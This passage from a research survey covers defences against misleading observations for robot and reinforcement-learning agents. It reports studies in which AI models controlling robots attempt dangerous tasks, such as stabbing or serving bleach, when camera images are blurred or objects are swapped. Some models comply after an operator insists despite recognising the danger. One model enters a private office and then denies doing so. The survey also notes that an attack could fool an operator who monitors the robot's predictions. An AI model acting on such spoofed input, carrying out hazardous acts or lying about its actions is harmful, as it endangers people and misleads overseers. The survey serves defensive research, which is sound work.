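*HOG-WAM* (2026) compares three world-action models with π0.5, a successor to π0, on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with and without image noise. The noise was much weaker than in Yan and colleagues' tests, with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels plus a little speckle. On several tasks it had no visible effect. For example, the three world-action models rang a bell in at least 98 of 100 attempts with or without noise. But when the task was to empty one bin into another, successes fell from 96 to 42 for a model called FastWAM and from 63 to 22 for π0.5. The HOG-WAM model, which is designed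 to resist such changes, fell from 99 to 70.

FastWAM's average success rate over seven tasks fell only from 99 to 85 per cent, so a robot can look robust on average and still lose more than half its successes on one task. The world-action models also did far better than π0.5 without noise, so part of their lead under noise comes from being better at the tasks.

These tests used random noise, and an attacker who searched for the most harmful change could probably do more damage. If such a change disrupted the robot's movement but left its predicted future looking normal, an operator monitoring the predictions would see the robot doing its job when it was actually doing something else.

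### Blurred and substituted images on a real robot

In November 2026, the research group Robocurve published RoboSpoof, a study of what general models do with a real robot when they can't see properly. Antipov (2026) describes the study in detail in the Russian-language article *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*. Five models took turns controlling a two-armed robot: Gemini 4 Argon, two versions of Claude (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5) and two of GPT (6.1 Sol and 6 Astra). Each model received new images from three cameras before choosing each movement.

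The researchers gave the models five tasks that they ought to refuse:

- stab an object that turns out to be a baby doll
- lower an electrical socket on an extension lead into water
- pour water into a toaster
- mix bleach with ammonia
- make a person a drink from a bottle of bleach

The researchers ran every task with clear camera images, with every frame blurred, and with the dangerous objects in the frames replaced by harmless ones. In the altered images, the doll and the socket became apples, the toaster became a saucepan, and the bottles of chemicals had ordinary drink labels. The real objects stayed where they were, and the instructions did not change.

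With clear images, the models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials, or 27 per cent. They did so in 263 trials with blurred images and 291 with substituted images. In the knife task, which most models had refused when the doll was visible, the rate rose to 85 per cent with blurred images and 100 per cent with substituted ones. In the drink task, it was 97 per cent with blurred images and 100 per cent with substituted ones.

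Gemini 4 Argon was the most cautious when the images were blurred, making attempts in 45 per cent of trials, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the other four models. With substituted images, Gemini's rate was 85 per cent. If the trials were divided evenly among the models, Gemini made attempts in 51 of its 60 trials, and the other four must have made attempts in all 240 of theirs.

The conditions with altered images produced similar totals but test different things. Substitution deceives the sensor, as the striped surfaces described earlier deceive a stereo camera. A person watching the same video would see an apple and have no reason not to cut it. The 291 attempts are therefore weak evidence of how well the models read images, but they confirm that a model whose safety depends on recognising the danger has no protection against an attacker who controls the video.

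Blur removes the information needed to identify the object without adding anything false, and the model can detect that the information is missing. Whether it should then act depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose stabbing a doll, or something worse, is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly refusing to cut an apple. If p is the probability that the object is dangerous to stab, the expected harm is 1,000p from acting and 1 − p from refusing, so the model should act only if p is below 1 in 1,001. A blurred shape on a table rarely justifies that much confidence, but four of the five models acted almost every time.

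Looking again could not have helped, because the blur covered every frame from every camera. Memory helped small agents when their observations were false, but it would not have helped here either, so the only good options were to ask or to stop.

The percentages measure how often a model goes ahead with a dangerous task, not how often an accident would follow. The bottles, cups and containers were empty and the socket had no power, so the robot could not have done the harm that the tasks describe. A separate neural network judged whether the robot had attempted the task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. All 900 trials used dangerous tasks, so they don't show whether Gemini recognised the risk of acting on a blurred image or would also have refused many harmless requests.

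The 27 per cent for clear images is not a general rate either. In RoboHarm, an earlier Robocurve study published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 received dangerous instructions with no interference. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. Blur cannot remove a refusal if the model would carry out the instruction anyway, so RoboSpoof could measure the effect of blur only because its models refused most of the time when the images were clear.

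### Hazards that the model noticed

A model that takes a dangerous action may have misread the scene, or it may have recognised the danger and acted anyway. Alt's SayDo test separates these cases. Each of its eleven tasks combines an ordinary request with a danger that the request doesn't mention. In one, a family member asks the robot to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt gave six models the same tasks in six forms, from a question in a chat about an imaginary robot to full control of a simulated arm. The information that reveals the danger was available in every form.

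Alt recorded what each model did in all 11,480 episodes, including harmless versions of the tasks, and whether it had mentioned the danger first. In the dangerous versions, the models took an unsafe action in 14 per cent of episodes in chat and 47 per cent with the simulated arm. Almost all of the increase came from three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2 to 80 per cent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10 per cent throughout.

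In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had identified the danger in its output before acting, so better vision would not have prevented these episodes. Some models refused at first but complied when the operator insisted, and this happened about twice as often when they were controlling a robot as in chat.

Misreading probably played a larger part once the models were in the control loop, where they failed to mention the danger in 32 per cent of unsafe episodes, compared with 3 per cent when they gave a single answer. Part of the difference arises because the classifier that looked for such mentions had less text to examine in the loop. But the task results also suggest a problem with images. When a picture replaced a written description of a candle under a curtain, unsafe answers rose from 26 to 57 out of 60. Alt notes that the height of the curtain above the candle is easier to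 see in some forms of the task than in others.

The two GPT models rarely acted unsafely in SayDo, but attempted nearly every dangerous task in RoboSpoof when the images were blurred. The comparison is rough because the tasks and robots differ, but it fits the view that these models can be careful when the danger is visible or written in a record they can look up, and are much less careful without such evidence.

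Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar mixture in five Claude models that controlled a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models almost always behaved well in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Even small misunderstandings could have serious consequences. For example, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the counts don't estimate how often this would happen in a home. In another situation, Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had been inside, so better perception would not have made its answer honest.

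## Training policies that resist misleading observations

Adversarial training includes altered images in a network's training so that such images are less likely to make it fail. This method helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, but early attempts to use it on agents achieved much less.

### Adding attacked frames

In 2017, Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir trained DQN agents on Atari games while an attack altered some of the frames. According to Zhang and colleagues, this training raised the score under attack in *Pong* only from −21 to −5, where +21 is perfect. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with attacks on half the frames, then tested the agent against an attack that used ten gradient steps per frame. The agent lost every point under attack, and it scored 10.1 instead of 21 without one. In *Freeway*, the training lowered the score without an attack from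 34.0 to 25.4 and left the score under attack at 0.

Robots trained under attack did even worse. A Hopper with ordinary training earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. A Hopper trained with an attack that altered its readings at half of the steps earned only 174 and 42, respectively.

An altered photograph of a cat keeps its label, so a classifier always has the right answer to learn from, whereas an agent has only its rewards. If an attack makes a Pong agent lose every point whatever it does, good and bad moves earn the same reward and the agent can't learn which is which. DQN's training targets also include the network's own estimate of the next screen's value, which may be wrong if the attack has altered that screen too. Much of the early work also trained on weak attacks, which took a single gradient step or followed the agent's own critic. An agent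 can learn to resist these and still fail against a better attack.

### A penalty on changes in output

Zhang and colleagues' alternative was to leave the agent's experience unaltered and add a penalty to the training objective. The bound on lost return suggests keeping the policy's output nearly constant across the perturbation set B(s), and the penalty measures how far it is from doing so. For a robot that draws its forces from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the penalty in state s is

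½ × max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / σ²

If the worst false reading moves one motor's average force from 0.3 to 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.5. Training minimises the usual loss plus κ (kappa) times the sum of these penalties over the visited states. A larger κ makes the policy smoother but less able to respond to real differences between states.

A DQN agent has no average force, so its penalty uses the Q-values. Let a* be the action the agent prefers on the true screen. The penalty is the largest amount by which any other action's Q-value exceeds that of a* on any allowed screen, with a floor at −c for a small positive c. Suppose the agent prefers "up", but on the worst allowed screen "stay" leads by 0.05. The penalty is then 0.05, and training lowers it until "up" leads by at least c on every allowed screen. If the true gap between the actions is smaller than c, the network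 can reach that lead only by exaggerating the gap. The penalty also favors the agent's own choice whether or not it is correct, so it can make a bad choice more stable.

Computing the penalty requires finding the worst false observation for every state in a training batch. As with the MAD attack, the gradient of the robot penalty is zero at the true observation, so a plain gradient search that starts there can't move. Zhang and colleagues solved this in two ways. One adds random noise to each step of the search, which moves it off the starting point. The other, convex relaxation, passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer to compute limits on the output. With this second method, training reduces an upper limit on the penalty, which may be well above the true value.

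Andam and colleagues found an error in the published code for the noisy search. It made the noise far too small early in training, when the budget is still growing from zero, so the search began almost exactly where the gradient vanishes. Other teams built their methods on this code and inherited the error. Andam and colleagues also found a huge gap between the values from the search and those from convex relaxation, so the search may miss the worst observation, the relaxation may greatly overestimate its effect, or both.

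The penalty still worked much better than attacked frames. With a gradient search, the DQN agents kept the following scores under ten-step attacks of 1/255 per pixel:

| Game | Natural score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Bank Heist | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| Road Runner | 34,032 | 20,402 |

In one case the penalty even improved performance without an attack. The Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 readings, had a return of 5,271 when trained without the penalty and 6,624 when trained with it. Under attack, its return rose from 884 to 6,074, though the attacks in this test were weaker than the trained adversary that Zhang and colleagues developed later.

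### Training in alternation with an adversary

A smooth network doesn't help if the policy itself leaves no margin for error, as the Hopper experiments suggested. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent and an adversary together, in repeated rounds:

1. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary plays a batch of episodes and learns to lower the agent's return.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the agent plays a batch of episodes with false readings and learns to raise its return.

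The agent and the adversary take turns training, with one round of updates per turn. The adversary plans over whole episodes, so the agent has to cope with sequences of false readings. The agent also has to learn from the readings it received. When Zhang and colleagues trained the agent's policy and value estimates on the true states instead, the agent performed worse.

They also gave some agents memory by using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The table shows results for the two robots that had the largest budget, 0.15 per scaled reading. "Critic attacks" is an older form of adversarial training in which the agent's critic guides the attack.

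| Training | Ant, natural | Ant, attacked | HalfCheetah, natural | HalfCheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Critic attacks | 3,469 | −672 | 5,241 | 447 |
| Penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Alternation | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Memory and alternation | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Memory, alternation and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

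The penalty alone kept the HalfCheetah running forwards under attack, but it halved the robot's return without an attack. Training the agent and the adversary in alternation reduced that return less but also gave less protection, especially on the Ant, where the adversary has to learn to control 111 readings. Giving the agent memory without alternating the training did not protect it.

The agent that combined memory, the penalty and alternation had the highest attacked return on both robots. Its natural loss was also smaller than the penalty-only agent's, at 13 per cent compared with 49 on the HalfCheetah and 6 compared with 25 on the Ant. The experiment doesn't show which part caused the improvement, because no agent had memory and the penalty without alternation. The agents also computed the penalty differently. Convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for an LSTM, so the LSTM agents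 used a two-step noisy search instead. Convex relaxation gives a looser upper limit, which penalises changes that no false reading can cause, and this may explain part of the penalty-only agent's large natural loss.

Whether a defence raises the average reward depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of episodes is under attack, the plain HalfCheetah agent averages 7,117(1 − p) − 660p, and the agent with the penalty averages 3,632(1 − p) + 3,028p. The penalty raises the average only if p is above 49 per cent. For the agent with all three defences, the threshold is 15 per cent on the HalfCheetah and 7 per cent on the Ant. These thresholds are based only on reward. If a robot running backwards might hit someone, the defence is worth having at a much lower p.

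### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

Alternation needs extra simulation, because the adversary has to practise too. WocaR-RL, which Yongyuan Liang and colleagues published in 2022, estimates the worst-case return without training an adversary. It adds a second value network, Q_worst, which it trains towards the target

r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

Here A(s′) is the set of actions that some allowed false observation could make the agent take in state s′. This rule uses the minimum Q-value over that set, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the maximum over all actions. For example, an agent might apply a motor force of 0.3 given the true reading and anything from 0.1 to 0.6 given the allowed false ones. The target then uses the force in that range with the lowest Q-value. The range comes from convex relaxation, and the minimum comes from a search of 50 gradient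 steps.

The policy learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value, so it can choose a slightly slower route that leaves room for mistakes. WocaR-RL also includes a smoothness penalty, weighted by the difference between a state's ordinary value and the worst-case value of its most harmful action. The weight is large at the edge of a cliff and small where all actions are about equally good. In principle, this lets the agent stay responsive to its observations where mistakes do little harm.

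The estimate may be too pessimistic for a robot with several motors, because the program computes a separate range for each motor and a single false observation may not be able to push all eight of the Ant's motors to their most harmful values at once. Andam and colleagues also report that the published code differs from the published method: it leaves out the weights on the penalty, and it computes the action ranges with a budget of 0.01 for every robot, a fifteenth of the budget usually used to attack the HalfCheetah.

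RADIAL, a method from 2021, trains the agent on a pessimistic version of its experience. If an action the agent took in training turned out better than expected, RADIAL uses the lowest probability for that action that the output limits allow under attack. If the action turned out worse than expected, it uses the highest. The method needs no second value network, but it treats each step separately and doesn't estimate how errors build up across steps.

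Andam and colleagues' own method, adversarial importance sampling (Advis), extends the idea to sequences. It estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes that the agent played without an attack. An episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of

π_worst(a | s) / π(a | s)

where π_worst is the pessimistic probability from RADIAL and π is the probability with which the agent actually chose the action. Episodes that an attack would make rarer count for less. The training objective then rewards a high estimated return under attack, or a small gap between it and the ordinary return.

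Such products quickly become extreme. If an attack makes each of 100 good actions 2 per cent less likely, their combined weight is 0.13. For 1,000 actions, it is about 2 in a billion, so the estimate would depend on a few episodes. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode and increase the budget gradually during training. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 24 per cent less time to train than the penalty and 34 per cent less than alternation.

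### How strong the adversary should be in training

An adversary can also be too strong for an agent to learn from. Training against the most harmful adversary they could find caused the large losses in natural return that Li and colleagues reported in December 2025. The HalfCheetah's attacked return rose from −213 to 1,079, but its natural return ended at only 1,412. The Ant earned 1,648 under attack and 1,709 without one, compared with 5,381 without an attack after plain training. Attacks reduced these agents' returns little, mainly because their natural returns were already low.

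Such training can get stuck. Suppose a robot's slow shuffle earns 1,400 with or without an attack, and a robust run would earn 5,000. Any gradual change from shuffling to running passes through half-learned runs that collapse under attack. Training that follows only improvements in the attacked return can't get past these runs, so the robot keeps shuffling. In a very small problem that Li and colleagues could map completely, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

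The proposed remedy, BARPO, replaces the most harmful adversary with one that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, as the MAD attack does. This resembles the smoothness penalty, but the agent acts on the false readings and learns from the rewards that follow. Changing only the adversary raised the HalfCheetah's natural return by 156 per cent and its attacked return by 209 per cent. With some ordinary training mixed in, the HalfCheetah's natural return was 4,837 and its attacked return was 3,181, while the Ant's were 5,024 and 2,825.

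BARPO's natural returns were at most 7 per cent below those of plain training, and on Hopper and Walker2d they were higher. Much of the earlier loss therefore came from the way the agents were trained, as Li and colleagues argue. The four robots still kept only 36 to 66 per cent of their natural return under the strongest attack, so these results don't show that an agent can be fully robust without losing natural return.

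*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. On open ground, a robot can recover from badly wrong readings. On a narrow bridge, the same error makes crossing impossible, and if the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent never learns to reach it. The method therefore looks for attacks that satisfy

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_normal − Q_worst)

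The three values are the best returns an agent could achieve under this attack, under the most harmful attack and without an attack, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the best return is 100 normally and 20 under the most harmful attack, an α of 0.6 requires that at least 68 remain achievable. α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. With α at 0.6, a safer route is worth taking roughly when it improves the worst-case return by more than 1.5 times the return it loses in normal conditions.

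The best achievable returns are unknown for a real robot, so the method uses the returns of a slightly older copy of the agent instead. A network estimates that copy's return at each attack strength, and the method finds the greatest strength that meets the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit.

The experiments took a trained HalfCheetah agent and trained it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust only near that strength. Agents trained at random strengths coped with a wider range, but the agent with α at 0.6 earned more than those agents at every strength tested and when there was no attack. The main tests used a one-step attack guided by a critic in both training and evaluation. In the 2021 experiments, a critic attack did far less damage to the plain HalfCheetah agent than a trained adversary did,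 so an agent that resists critic attacks may have no defence against a trained adversary.

### The same defence in different tests

Each team usually tests the older defences again alongside its own. For the HalfCheetah, with the same budget of 0.15, three teams measured these natural and attacked returns:

| Defence | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
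|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3,632 → 3,028 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,903 → 3,796 |
| Alternation, no memory | 5,417 → 2,170 | – | 5,401 → 343 |
| RADIAL | – | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,054 → 4,028 |
| WocaR-RL | – | 4,723 → 2,270 | 5,666 → −89 |
| BARPO | – | 4,837 → 3,181 | – |
| Advis | – | – | 4,781 → 4,111 |

WocaR-RL was the best of the older methods in Li and colleagues' tests and the worst in Andam and colleagues'. RADIAL ranked higher in Andam and colleagues' tests than in Li and colleagues'. In each study, the team's own method had the highest return under attack on this robot.

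Part of the difference comes from the attackers. Earlier studies typically tested each agent against 30 to 200 adversaries, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328. When they ran one attack with 432 settings against six defences, the most damaging 5 per cent of settings had little in common across defences, so an attack tuned on one defence can make another look safe. If 1 per cent of the settings break an agent, the chance of missing all of them is 74 per cent with 30 randomly chosen settings, 13 per cent with 200, and 1 per cent with 432.

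RADIAL and the penalty did better in 2026 than in 2025. Stronger attacks can't explain this, but the agents also differed. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median, while Andam and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the best return under attack. They also tested each method without the smoothness penalty that earlier studies often combined with it, which may have hurt WocaR-RL in particular. Zhang and colleagues used an older version of the simulator. Returns from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking defences.

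The ranking can also depend on how a study summarises results across attacks. In Andam and colleagues' tests, the agent with the best average return over all attackers earned almost nothing against a few of them. The overall average does not show this, but the single lowest return may be too strict a measure if such an attacker is unlikely. Andam and colleagues therefore also report the average return against the most damaging 1 to 10 per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis did better than the penalty against the most damaging 2 per cent, but the penalty did better when the average included more attackers.

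Advis had the highest minimum return on all three robots in the main comparison, but its lead over RADIAL on the HalfCheetah was only 2 per cent, far less than the variation between episodes. On the Hopper and Walker2d the lead was clearer, and so was the price:

| Defence | Hopper, natural | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, natural | Walker2d, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
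| RADIAL | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| Alternation | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

On the Hopper, Advis had the lowest natural return of these methods and still lost 40 per cent of it under attack. When Andam and colleagues raised the attack budget on the Walker2d from 0.05 to 0.1, one of their three attacks cut the Advis agent's return from 3,190 to 910.

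### Filters that need no retraining

An engineer who can't retrain an agent may try to clean its observations with a filter instead. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested such filters on six agents, three that land a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) and three that drive on a simulated motorway. It covered every combination of agent, attack and filter, including no attack and no filter, for a total of 192 cases and 115,200 episodes. A score of 1 means that, averaged over several budgets, the agent earned as much reward as it did without an attack or a filter. A negative score means that its total reward fell below zero.

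| Filter | LunarLander, DQN, one-step attack | LunarLander, SAC, ten-step attack | Motorway, SAC, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last three observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Clipping unusual values | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Replacing suspicious observations | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Several filters did more harm than the attacks. The last filter replaces any suspicious reading with the most recent one that didn't look suspicious. A spacecraft's readings change quickly near the ground, and a filter that discards the new ones leaves the agent steering by old information. Averaging has a milder version of the same problem, because the average of three readings describes roughly where the vehicle was one step earlier. That may be why it helped the lander under attack but nearly halved the score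 of the SAC driver, which the attack had not affected.

The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every filter, even the filters that ruined the SAC driver's readings. It may have learned to do the same thing whatever it observes, like the *Freeway* agent that could play a fixed sequence of moves, so its score may not support Mohan and colleagues' view that the motorway is largely robust. The modest gains from averaging are also uncertain, because the attacks targeted the agent's network without taking the filter into account. An attacker who knew about the averaging could push three readings in a row in the same direction.

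### Changes outside the perturbation set

All the training methods above prepare an agent for a particular perturbation set, usually small independent changes to each pixel or reading. A camera's view also changes in other ways, for instance when the light changes or someone knocks the camera. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on such changes, which can be made without any knowledge of the agent: brightness and contrast, blur, compression, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, and a slight change of perspective.

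Rotating the image by 3 degrees reduced ordinary agents' average *Pong* score to −20.6, and shifting it two pixels one way and one pixel the other reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible. Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents trained with the smoothness penalty or RADIAL, and concluded that the ordinary ones were more robust to such changes. The difference was clearest for brightness, where adding between 3.1 and 20 of the 255 levels to every pixel made a robustly trained agent fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one.

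This is surprising, because such training usually covers a shift of one level in every pixel. The protection seems to end soon beyond the range of changes covered in training. Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while a change in brightness affects its coarse structure, and that training against fine changes makes an agent more sensitive to coarse ones.

Korkmaz's other results only partly support the conclusion. When the change settings were chosen to harm ordinary agents, nearly all agents of every type failed in *Pong* and *Bank Heist*, so most of these tests don't distinguish between the types. An exception was blur in *Bank Heist*, which reduced the ordinary agent's score by 98 per cent and the score of the agent with the smoothness penalty by 0.3 per cent. This fits the idea that the penalty makes an agent rely less on fine detail, which blur removes.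 But the RADIAL agent also lost 98 per cent, so training against small changes doesn't always have this effect.

Li and colleagues suggest the opposite, that enough robustness may help an agent generalise. They studied robots' sensor readings, not camera images, so their results don't directly contradict Korkmaz's. Both findings can be true if robust training makes an agent less sensitive to some differences and more sensitive to others.

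Changes in brightness alone would be fairly easy to handle. A single number describes a uniform change, so an engineer can train the network on the whole range of brightness or correct the image before the network receives it. Rotating or shifting the image also takes only one or two numbers to describe. Adding rotations and shifts to the training covers the changes the engineer thought of, but a robot in a new building may encounter others.

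## Guarantees and detection at the moment of action

The returns under attack in the last section came from the strongest attacks each team tried, so an agent that survived them may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate removes this doubt for a stated set of attacks because it rests on a proof that covers every attack in that set. An agent can compute some certificates while it runs and use them to choose its next action.

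### The action with the best guaranteed value

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) introduced CARRL, a method that makes trained DQN agents choose actions more cautiously. CARRL assumes that the true observation lies within a known distance ε of the one the agent receives. For each action, the agent computes a lower bound on the Q-value over all observations within that distance, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

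Suppose the network estimates action A at 7 and action B at 5.5. Within the allowed distance, A's value could be as low as 2, but B's never falls below 5. An ordinary DQN agent takes A, and an agent with CARRL takes B. If no action's value can exceed 8 within that distance, taking B loses at most 3 compared with the best action for the true state. The agent can compute this bound without knowing the true state.

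This guarantee concerns the network's Q-values, which may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training found the correct values. The Q-values also don't account for later attacks, which can cause further losses.

### Why the limits loosen with depth

A program finds the limits one layer at a time, as in the training methods that use convex relaxation. In the simplest version, it calculates a unit's lowest possible sum by using the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. If the unit replaces negative sums with zero, the program replaces any negative limit with zero too.

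These ranges are always safe but often too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit doubles it, giving a range of 0.8 to 1.2, and another passes it on unchanged. The next layer subtracts the second value from the first, so the true result is x again. But the program treats the two units as independent and combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, so it gets 0.2 to 0.8. After a second round of the same calculation, the range runs from −0.4 to 1.4, nine times as wide as the true one.

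CARRL avoids this error by bounding each unit with linear formulas in the original inputs, so that 2x − x cancels to x. Its bounds are still loose at any unit that could be either on or off. If a unit's sum z lies between −1 and 1, CARRL bounds its output between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. At z = −1, the lower bound is −0.5, although the unit never outputs a negative number. Loose bounds widen the ranges in the next layer, so more units there could be either on or off. Exact bounds would avoid this, but finding them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

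In small problems, the looseness of CARRL's limits hardly mattered. When a simulated robot had to avoid pedestrians, a slower method with tighter limits chose the same action as CARRL more than 99 per cent of the time for small ε. In Cartpole, where the agent earns a point for each step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, an attack cut an ordinary agent's score from the maximum of 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. The agent's network had only two layers of four units.

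An agent becomes too cautious if ε is too large. With a high ε, the robot that had to avoid pedestrians ran away from them and never reached its goal.

For Pong, Everett and colleagues did not use these limits. Their adversary could only move the ball down, and by at most seven pixels, so the agent listed the positions where the ball might really be, ran the network on each, and took the action with the best worst case. This recovered much of the lost score when the agent assumed roughly the right shift. The method offers no protection against other changes to the screen.

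### Noise and the return of a whole episode

A second kind of certificate comes from adding random noise to everything the agent observes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number in each observation, both in training and afterwards. An altered observation with noise on top looks much like an unaltered one with noise on top, so the adversary has less influence. Some actions may still change, but the certificate covers the total reward. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when there is no adversary, then under attack it reaches that score with a probability of at least

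Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. B is the adversary's budget for the whole episode, measured as the Euclidean length of all its changes taken together. If 95 per cent of noisy episodes succeed, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. A budget equal to σ reduces this to 0.645, which gives a guaranteed success rate of 74 per cent. If the budget is twice σ, the guaranteed rate is 36 per cent.

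Similar formulas already existed for image classifiers, but an adversary that attacks an agent can watch how it reacts to one noisy observation and adjust its next change accordingly. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptation does not weaken the guarantee. The worst case is an adversary that uses its whole budget on a single number in the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which the adversary does exactly as much damage as the formula allows, so no better formula can hold for every environment.

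However, the budgets are small. A budget equal to the noise's standard deviation, σ, allows a change of length 0.032σ per step when spread evenly over 1,000 steps. In Pong, each step brings one new frame of 7,056 pixels. Changing every pixel by one brightness level produces a change of length 0.33 for one frame and 10.4 for 1,000 frames. To guarantee 74 per cent against that attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of 10.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is too much for any agent to find the ball.

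Kumar and colleagues tested a version of Pong that ends after the first point, usually within about 100 steps. They estimated the agent's success rate from 10,000 noisy games. In this game and in Cartpole, the score they could guarantee against any attack within the budget was higher than an undefended agent's score under one actual attack.

For a full game of Pong, the certificate was useless. The formula allows for environments where one disturbance spoils all later rewards, whereas in Pong one lost point hardly affects the next. An attacker who wants to spoil 21 rounds instead of one needs about 4.6 times the budget (the square root of 21), but the agent can't tolerate 4.6 times as much noise. If the noise σ stays the same and the budget B rises from σ to 4.6σ, the guarantee drops from 74 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

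Later work has changed what the certificate measures or how it is computed. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to compute a lower bound on the average total reward directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a measure that can give extra weight to bad episodes. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially against stronger attacks, but too much risk aversion lowered them again.

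### Certified actions and certified scores

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use noise to certify single actions as well. Their agent averages its Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the screen, and the average can't change abruptly from one screen to a similar one. Rescale the averages so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two best. The agent's choice then stays the same for any change shorter than

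r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

With q₁ at 0.8 and q₂ at 0.5, r is 0.42σ. More noise raises σ but also obscures the screen, which brings q₁ and q₂ closer together. In Pong, most agents did best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03. With σ at 0.03, r is about 0.013 in this example, which covers a change of three brightness levels in one pixel but not a change of one level in every pixel.

The estimates also contain sampling error. With 10,000 copies, the gap between q₁ and q₂ must exceed about 0.024 before the method can certify anything. In Pong, a wrong move that only delays a gain by one decision may lose the agent 0.008 of a point, or 0.004 on the rescaled axis if values run from −1 to 1. Certifying a gap that small would take about 375,000 copies. Even 10,000 copies took between two and nine seconds on the researchers' machines, but a Pong agent decides 15 times a second.

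Close decisions matter less. Wu and colleagues found that in Pong, r is small while the ball flies towards the opponent and largest while it approaches the agent's paddle, when a wrong move would lose the point.

CROP can certify a total score by searching a tree of possible games. In each state, it lists every action that an attack of size ε could cause, follows all of them, and reports the lowest score at the end of any branch. In *Freeway*, an agent trained with RADIAL was guaranteed to score at least 2 within 200 steps, even if the attacker changed every screen by a Euclidean distance of 1.2. For the more robust agents, this lower bound often equalled the score under an actual attack, so the search had found the true worst case. In *Pong*, the search could guarantee a score above zero only against very small attacks.

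The search applies to one starting state in a game without chance events. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the game, and some runs took four to five days. Each state's guarantee also has only 95 per cent confidence, so if the attacker could change the action in 20 states, the confidence in all 20 results together is 36 per cent. CROP includes a faster method that adds noise to whole episodes, but unlike Kumar and colleagues' proof, its proof does not cover an attacker who adapts.

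Noise-based certificates don't depend on a network's internal structure, so in principle they extend to vision-language-action models. But they can only certify success that a model achieves under noise, and noise made OpenVLA fail most of the Object tasks in Yan and colleagues' tests. Training on noisy images might help. Estimating the success rate would still take many trials, and 10,000 one-minute trials on a real arm take about a week.

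### Detecting attacks by curvature

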